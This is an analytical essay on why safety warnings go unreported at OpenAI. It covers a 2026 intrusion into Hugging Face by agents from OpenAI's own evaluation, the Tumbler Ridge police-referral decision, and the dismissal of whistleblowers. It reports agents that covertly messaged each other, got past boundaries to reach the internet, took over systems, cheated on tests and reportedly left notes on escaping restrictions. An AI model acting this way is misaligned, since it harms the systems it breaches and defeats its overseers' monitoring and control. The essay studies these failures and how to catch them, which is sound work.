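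The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert.

| Date | Who | What they learned | What happened next | Distance from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not hear of it | 46 days before |
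| 27 June | On-call staff | An alert came from agents using the message board | The evaluation continued | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal system | Testing resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 20 July | Security staff | OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face | OpenAI shut the evaluation down | 9 days after |

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so their investigation did not cover the warnings in May and June.

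OpenAI may have missed an even earlier sign. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences as early as 13 May. He believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion if it had noticed this activity. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the company had described. If no employee saw the activity at the time, nobody could have reported it or left it to a colleague to report, and only better monitoring would have helped.

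### Did staff understand the signs?

OpenAI's main explanation is that people did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied. Stuckey likewise wrote that the investigators' theory in early July was "wildly different" from what the company later learned.

This is believable because an agent in a hacking test is meant to look for weaknesses, so an alert about suspicious activity could seem like a sign that the test was working. Agents also often cheat on tests, mostly by taking simple shortcuts such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI describes preventing cheating as a constant effort. Staff who were used to it could have mistaken a few odd messages for another shortcut. If so, they were like the participants in Brink and colleagues' experiment who had only weak evidence of fraud, and other witnesses may have made little difference.

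Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for why the people who noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access did not tell the security leaders. They could have reported that agents had got past a barrier, even if they did not know why or thought it would turn out to be harmless.

The decision on 27 June may also have reassured others. An engineer who found the message board in early July and heard that on-call staff had already looked into it would have had good reason to think it was safe. This would be pluralistic ignorance, as among GM's committees, rather than diffusion of responsibility. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

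### Did they have anywhere to send a warning?

OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that a response may need specialists from several teams. A researcher who sees an agent reach the internet might treat it as a training fault and discuss it with the people who train the model. A security engineer would be more likely to treat the same event as a breach. Each could respond sensibly by their own team's standards without the other hearing about it.

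OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, so staff had at least one formal way to report concerns. The company is now adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, which suggests that the old plan gave less guidance on such cases. An employee could have known about the plan without realising that it applied to agents leaving each other messages.

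A gap between researchers and security staff explains what happened in May better than what happened in June. The on-call staff were responding to a security alert on 27 June, yet eight days later the leaders of a security response did not know what the on-call staff had found. The finding either never left the on-call staff or stopped somewhere on the way up, which a lack of contact between departments would not explain.

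Two groups knew about the message board, but those leaders did not hear about it from either. Two such failures would be less surprising if they had a common cause, such as the lack of a rule covering this kind of behaviour. But the case is weak evidence of a common cause, since it attracted attention because the warnings failed. Similar information may have reached the right people on other occasions without making the news.

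### Pressure to release models on time

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that at least two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

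The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollections alone. The employees, who spoke anonymously, are the source for the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures. But OpenAI's own account supports their concern. The company had automated systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the intrusion. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring knowing what the agents did.

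Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain what happened to this warning, because the two employees did not leave the matter to others and the executives they wrote to had the authority to act. But the exchange may have made reporting seem futile, at least to the two employees and any colleagues who heard about it. An engineer who knows that executives turned down a request for more monitoring has less reason to report an ambiguous message board to them.

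It is less clear that pressure explains the silence in May or the decision on 27 June. The emails were about monitoring in general and don't show that a deadline influenced the on-call staff. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a release date may have had less influence on its testing. However, testing resumed only two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, which could reflect haste or an honest belief that the repairs had worked.

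Pressure and diffusion of responsibility can also strengthen each other. Stopping a test delays colleagues' work, which is a bigger problem when the schedule is tight. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, the more a witness loses by acting, the more likely it is that every witness stays silent. An executive who insists on the schedule can therefore make employees more likely to wait for each other to speak up, even if none of them expects to be punished for it.

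### The case for diffusion of responsibility

The public evidence fits diffusion of responsibility but does not establish it. WIRED says it is unclear why the staff who knew about the message board apparently did not tell Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. When the magazine asked, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that the company could have responded earlier and said it was still improving its coordination.

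Diffusion of responsibility could explain why both groups stayed silent. The team that noticed the internet access in May could have assumed that security staff monitored such traffic and would deal with it. The on-call staff in June could have assumed that the researchers running the evaluation knew what their agents were doing. That assumption would have been unsafe because, according to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert those researchers. But these are guesses about what people thought, and both groups would also have stayed silent if they had considered the message board unimportant.

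More people may have known about the agents' odd behaviour than OpenAI's timeline suggests. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* carries a Reuters report from July in which three unnamed people described an agent that had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were linked to the intrusion, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. If many people knew, diffusion of responsibility is more plausible, because each person had more colleagues to rely on. This depends on when the sources learned of the events, since anyone who found out after the intrusion could not have prevented it.

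Diffusion of responsibility does not explain the decision on 27 June well. The on-call staff had a duty to respond, and they investigated and decided for themselves how serious the danger was, though they may have been wrong. Diffusion could explain only why they didn't then pass their finding on, if they believed that someone else would.

Messages written at the time would be better evidence than interviews, in which people may not recognise how much they relied on others. Diffusion of responsibility would be more likely if a researcher wrote in May that security must already be dealing with the internet access, and misunderstanding more likely if she called it a harmless bug. The messages might also show that she told her manager, in which case the warning stalled higher up. Some of this evidence may yet become public. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI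 to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

### The new escalation rules

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Much of this was still a plan at the time. The technical report describes a framework in development that will sort warning signs by severity and set a response for each level. Signs that require escalation will include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

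The team saw both in May. Under such a list, its members would have had to report the behaviour even if they had not worked out what the message board meant. OpenAI says the protocol will apply to what employees notice as well as to automated alerts. This addresses misunderstanding and the lack of a clear channel. It also makes diffusion of responsibility harder, because a person with an explicit duty to report has less excuse for leaving it to others. But if the rule applies equally to everyone who sees the behaviour, each of them may still assume that a colleague has filed the report.

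A stricter rule applies to the most severe automated alerts, which page researchers and security engineers at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can end the experiment themselves.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. If OpenAI had put the alert in its most severe category, which is uncertain, the new rule would have required them to have a reason to let the evaluation continue. They would not have had one, because the alert was genuine and agents were using the message board. The rule also protects an engineer from embarrassment if she halts an expensive test over what turns out to be nothing, since she has only done what her employer asked. Stop-work rules in other industries offer the same protection.

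OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That is quick enough to make a difference, because the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone. A decision left until the next morning's meeting could have come too late.

The page goes to several people, which could recreate the problem of the fault message sent to eight engineers. A researcher may expect the security engineer to pause the test, while the security engineer waits for the researcher, who knows the test better. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. That system would not help if someone answers and then assumes that another person will pause the test. Naming one person to make the decision for each alert would solve that problem.

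Responders may also be tempted to dismiss an alert as false just before the 30-minute deadline, especially if most earlier alerts were false. To discourage this, OpenAI could have someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed alerts.

The new rules do less about pressure from executives. The two employees who emailed executives knew whom to tell, but the executives put the schedule first. A right to stop a test is of little use if the person who holds it reports to someone whose main concern is the release date. Whether the rules reduce this pressure will depend partly on who can overrule a pause and on what grounds.

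### Who took over the Preparedness team's work

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams took over the work on biological and cyber risks, according to a summary of the newspaper's account in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, adds in a Hindi article on the same report that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the safety of AI that can improve itself.

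OpenAI disputes this, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, specialists lead the work on particular risks. The accounts differ mainly on whether those specialists still form a team. The change cannot explain the missed warnings, because even on the Financial Times' account it came after the intrusion.

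Dividing the work by type of risk could still affect how OpenAI handles the next warning. It is clear who should deal with a model that gives advice on making a pathogen, but less clear who should deal with agents that secretly message each other, since that could be a cybersecurity problem, a training problem or neither. Each specialist could reasonably think the problem belonged to another. If someone brought it to Jain, she could decide who should handle it, because all three research leaders report to her.

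## OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge: a dozen reviewers and one decision

The 2026 warnings about OpenAI's agents apparently never reached the company's security leaders. A year earlier, employees in a different part of OpenAI had taken a warning to senior managers, who considered it and decided not to act.

In June 2025, an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

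On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, it discovered that she had used a second account.

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban. Public information about the internal debate comes from the Journal's reporting and from people who are suing the company, whose claims no court has tested.

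### The rule on calling the police

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the account did not meet this threshold. O'Leary (2026) added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests the old criteria gave those details a lot of weight.

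The attack came eight months after the ban. Van Rootselaar may have had no definite plan in June 2025, so the managers may have applied the rule correctly. Requiring a risk to be imminent rules out an early referral for someone who is dangerous but not yet ready to act.

But her messages may have been fairly specific. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that OpenAI banned her for discussing an attack on a real shopping mall. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Both can be true, and the police could have acted on a threat to a mall without knowing about the school.

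### How often should a company call?

OpenAI defends a strict threshold by arguing that referrals can do harm too. After the attack, the company said it tries not to over-enforce its policies, partly because a police visit can be distressing. O'Leary also stressed the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. Heidi Tworek, a professor of history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, says in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) that people often say "I'm going to kill them" without meaning it, and that a broad duty to report could lead to more policing of vulnerable groups.

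Some invented figures show how false alarms can add up. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they refer five of the 10 and 1% of the rest to the police. That makes about 105 referrals, and one in 21 concerns a real attacker. Under a looser rule, they refer nine of the 10 and 10% of the rest. That makes about 1,000 referrals, and one in 112 concerns a real attacker. The looser rule refers four more attackers and about 900 more harmless people. Many people would accept 900 awkward conversations to prevent one school shooting. They might hesitate if some of those referrals sent armed officers to the home of a distressed teenager, or if the police could rarely stop an attack based on a chat log.

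The case for a lower threshold is also strong. A referral does not convict anyone, and it lets the police combine the company's information with their own. Israel National News' *Scene of mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge* reports that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this, and the police didn't know about her messages. An officer who knew this history might have seen urgency in an account that looked ambiguous to OpenAI.

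British Columbia argues in its lawsuit against OpenAI that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That is possible, but earlier police visits did not prevent it, and nobody can know what another visit would have achieved.

A company can also refer more cases to the police without lowering the threshold for every flagged account. Some of the reviewers who read the messages in this case wanted to call the police. If OpenAI gave extra weight to such recommendations, it would probably catch some cases that a strict rule misses, with fewer added false alarms than if it loosened the rule for everyone.

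OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, argued that technology companies should have to report conversations about causing harm, just as anyone who overheard such talk would naturally call 911. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who overhears a threat knows the setting and can often judge the speaker's tone, while OpenAI's reviewers have only text from strangers, though they can read back through days of messages.

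### The apology and the new criteria

In a letter dated 23 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). Altman did not mention that employees had recommended a referral, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

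O'Leary's letter of 26 February had already set out the policy changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it were discovered today. The Next Web points out that these changes are voluntary and that, as of April, no Canadian law required AI companies to report such threats.

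O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had brought in experts "several months ago" to help refine its criteria, so the looser criteria may have been in force before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but it had already reviewed her account under the old one. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI re-examined past cases. A company that loosens its criteria could go back over the accounts it recently decided not to refer, starting with those its reviewers had disagreed about.

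### Who made the decision

Diffusion of responsibility does not explain why OpenAI didn't call the police, because employees spoke up and their warning reached managers who had the authority to act on it. If only one reviewer had read the messages, she would have had no colleagues to leave the matter to, but she would still have had to persuade the same managers under the same rule.

The public accounts mostly agree that managers made the decision, but not on which managers. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their allegation that the company's investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police. The September plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled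 the team, and that Altman approved this. They say they believe this, which is weaker than having a document that shows it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any role. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who weighed the danger to the public were also responsible for the company's image, whereas in Kwon's account the decision stayed among people whose job was to apply the referral rule.

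In a third version, from Quiroz-Gutierrez, the dozen employees debated the question and themselves decided not to report. Diffusion of responsibility would be more plausible in that case, because each employee could have relied on the group's judgement instead of their own. But The Decoder and The Next Web, which draw on the same Journal reporting, both describe managers rejecting a recommendation from staff.

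### Does passing a concern upward end the duty?

After the managers decided not to call the police, the employees who had wanted to call could accept the decision, ask someone more senior to reconsider it, or contact the police themselves, with whatever protection the law gave to external reports.

A reviewer could easily have felt at this point that she had done her part. Her job was to assess the account and make a recommendation, and someone with more authority had considered it. The ban may have made the decision easier to accept, because OpenAI had at least done something. Unlike a witness who counts on a colleague to act, she knew that nobody would call the police, but she could regard that decision as her manager's. In the seizure experiment, a report ended the emergency, but here the danger remained.

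There is a good argument for letting the duty end there. Suppose 12 reviewers independently assess the same accounts, and each wrongly sees a serious threat in 5% of the harmless ones. If every reviewer who disagreed with her managers called the police herself, about 46% of the harmless accounts would be reported. In effect, the most worried reviewer would set the company's threshold. Users would also have little protection if each reviewer could decide alone whether to disclose their private conversations.

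However, an employee who believes that people may die has more reason to persist than one who disagrees about a spam filter. She could ask for a second review by someone who took no part in the first. The company would still make the final decision, and she would have an option besides accepting the refusal or breaking confidentiality.

No public evidence shows what these employees felt during the debate or after the managers declined. The closest is Kwon's remark that people on these teams know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives", which suggests that the sense of duty can last long after a case is closed. But Kwon was defending the company against lawsuits and speaking about its staff in general, so his remark is weak evidence of what the people who reviewed this account felt.

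### Silence, an unowned decision and a wrong decision

To the people of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI seemed to have stayed silent, because it had seen the messages and had not told the police. Very different failures inside an organisation can lead to the same silence.

| Failure | Example | How to recognise it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | A whole team knows that a supplier is failing, and the manager never hears of it | No warning in anyone's messages or notes | Ask particular people what they have seen |
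| Someone reports, but nobody owns the decision | GM's committees discuss the stalling cars for years | Many meetings, but no name beside the decision | Name one person who must decide by a set date |
| An owner decides wrongly, or under a bad rule | OpenAI's managers decline to call the police | A recommendation and a recorded refusal | Change the rule, or review refusals |

Going by most accounts, Tumbler Ridge belongs in the last row. A campaign to make OpenAI's reviewers speak up would have changed nothing in June 2025, because they had already spoken up. It could have done harm if executives had taken it as proof that they had solved the problem. The case would move to the middle row if the company's records showed that the recommendation had passed between departments and nobody could say who had refused it.

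A bad rule and a bad decision also need different remedies. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today implies that the old rule was at fault. The plaintiffs argue that managers overrode a sound assessment for the wrong reasons. If so, looser criteria would not prevent managers from doing it again. Comparing the account with others from the same months would help to show which explanation is right. If managers referred other users whose messages were no more alarming than Van Rootselaar's, the rule cannot explain why they did not refer her.

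The deaths alone don't prove that the old rule was bad, because any rule that spares most harmless users will sometimes miss a dangerous one. Even the looser rule in the invented example misses one attacker in 10. The stronger evidence against the old rule is that OpenAI's own staff recognised the danger and the rule gave their judgement too little weight.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, and by November OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. OpenAI has asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss them. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to alert the police. Under California law, a licensed psychotherapist can have a duty to protect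 people whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI says this duty does not apply to a chatbot or its maker. The company has also asked for the cases to go to British Columbia, a request that Corley was due to hear on 17 December.

On 3 December, Corley largely rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages such as instructions for making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026). The logs should make it easier to judge how alarming the messages were in June 2025, but they won't show who refused the referral or why.

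The official inquiries in Canada may not show this either. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour. There will also be a coroner's inquest, presumably focused on the deaths. The internal messages about the referral are most likely to come out if the lawsuits go ahead and the plaintiffs can demand them as evidence.

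## Speaking up inside AI companies: fear, dismissal and joint letters

The reviewers who wanted OpenAI to warn the Canadian police took their concern to managers and apparently went no further. An employee who takes a concern outside her company can lose her job. Until 2024, even former OpenAI employees could lose money for criticising the company.

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused. This put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies.

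According to an online post cited by AIWI, over 500 former employees were bound for life by such a promise, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. In May 2024, after the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and would release most former staff from the promise. The number released is therefore probably much higher than five, since few people have a reason to announce their release.

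The agreements could also have worsened diffusion of responsibility. Former employees usually risk less by speaking than current employees do, because the company can't dismiss them, so current employees may reasonably leave public criticism to them. If the former employees had signed away their right to criticise the company, current employees could have been relying on people who would not speak.

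### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they also asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

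The last request went furthest, but it leaves open who decides that a process has failed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the reviewers' warning reached managers, who considered it and rejected it. An employee might call that a failure, while her employer would say the process had worked and the managers had disagreed with her.

About half of the signatories withheld their names. Of the seven whom AIWI names, five had left OpenAI, one had left Google DeepMind and one still worked at Google DeepMind, so the current OpenAI employees who signed apparently all did so anonymously. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the anonymity, because someone who signs anonymously has already decided to act. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", according to The Verge Today. They also argued that whistleblower laws gave them little protection, since those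 laws focus on illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal.

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, VentureBeat reported. By August it also had a hotline for employees' safety concerns. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, asked how staff were using the hotline and how OpenAI followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. The question about follow-up is more relevant to whether employees think reporting is futile, because those who call a hotline and hear nothing back have little reason to call again.

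These changes did not address every problem that critics had described. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. A researcher in that position may learn which papers get approved without ever being threatened with dismissal.

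### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three had raised concerns inside the company about new AI designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. They wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that would stop people from checking a model's written reasoning. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

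On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help with its investigation. He denies giving The Information any confidential information.

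OpenAI explained its position in a public note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints. The fired researchers gave their side in interviews, an open letter and posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and their safety concerns played no part | OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled |
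| Contact with outsiders | They handled sensitive information outside established procedures | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt |
| Disappearing messages | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls them a basic security precaution |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason; she opened one email by mistake and reported it |

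Both accounts could be true. A researcher can break an information rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither side can show what the researchers sent.

OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes, but it has not said publicly what the breach was. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. He contrasts the case with the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal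 Chats*, he disputes that it was a leak and says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The three researchers' letter, dated 8 October, asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman what information the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the Democrats wanted answers by 13 November.

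On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Altman had earlier endorsed giving such assessors access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the agreements provide much less. They are short pilots that give no access to the company's internal chat and limit whom the assessors can talk to. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

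The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang had already said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The agreements give assessors access to documents and test results, which they can examine even if employees are afraid to speak. But an assessor may not know which of thousands of records to open unless an employee tells them.

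### Leaving because staying seems useless

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 after more than three years. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, summarises his Atlantic essay explaining why. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge, which guarantees some failures. His examples were the Hugging Face intrusion and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where people build in backups so that no single fault or mistake leads to disaster.

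Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but he considered this next to impossible because everything there moved so fast. He was clearly describing futility. He did not expect a colleague to make the argument for him, and in this summary he did not describe a fear of punishment.

Jan Leike gave similar reasons in 2024, when he resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team working on how to control highly capable AI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, though two had reportedly lost their jobs over alleged leaks.

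A resignation can draw public attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who was willing to raise problems in the company's meetings. If her colleagues have always relied on her to object to risky tests, they may be slow to start objecting themselves, and the first risky test after she leaves may go ahead without an objection.

### What the evidence says about staff

The best collection of individual cases comes from AIWI, which reviewed more than 70 cases at AI and large technology companies and published 22. The whistleblowers are publicly known in six of the published cases. In all six cases, they tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company changed something afterwards.

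These cases are encouraging for anyone who fears that speaking up is futile, but they can't show how often it works. AIWI chose them from a larger set, and an employee whose warning achieved nothing is less likely to become well known. Some of the employees also suffered much more than others for speaking up. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remained unemployed. Another of the six still works for the company whose product he criticised.

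In the other 16 cases, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI dates these to a single year, while the six named cases unfolded over much longer periods. Six of the 16 cases involved OpenAI and five involved Elon Musk's company xAI. In one xAI case, diffusion of responsibility did not stop more than 30 current and former workers from describing how the company's chatbot produced sexual images of children at users' request.

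The number of anonymous cases suggests that fear is important, since these people were willing to act once they could hide their names. The number may also reflect more reporters covering AI companies. Anonymity offers limited protection. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had seen the information. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of these accounts.

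All 22 cases involve people who spoke up, so they contain little information about those who stayed silent. AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff could use. Its results will be hard to generalise because employees with complaints are more likely to take part.

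*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much more dramatic figure from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, which found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

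The figure deserves little weight. It is unclear how many people answered or how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) or anyone whose job involves AI. The figure would also count someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result.

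The question was whether people had ever kept quiet, so even with a perfect sample, the 82% would not measure how often they do. An employee who raises nine out of ten concerns has a more than 80% chance of having stayed silent at least once by her sixteenth. The question also specified professional risk as the reason, so it would miss people who kept quiet because they expected somebody else to speak.

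Direct evidence from AI companies therefore more strongly supports fear of retaliation and a belief that reporting is useless as reasons for silence than it supports diffusion of responsibility, but almost nobody has looked for diffusion there. People who are afraid or think reporting is useless can say so in an essay or to a journalist. A researcher who assumed that security staff had already seen an alert has no such experience to describe, and may not remember making the assumption.

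### How a dismissal can make everyone wait

Fear can also reduce reporting by strengthening the diffusion of responsibility. Suppose ten researchers know of the same problem, and the dismissal of an outspoken colleague raises the expected personal harm of reporting it from a tenth of the gain to half. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, any of the ten would still report the problem if she alone knew about it. But because ten people know, each now reports it with a probability of 7% instead of 23%, so it becomes much more likely that nobody does.

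The dismissal has made each of these researchers keener for somebody else to speak up, though none is too frightened to do it alone. If they were surveyed afterwards about why they had kept quiet, most would probably mention the dismissal and few would mention their nine colleagues.

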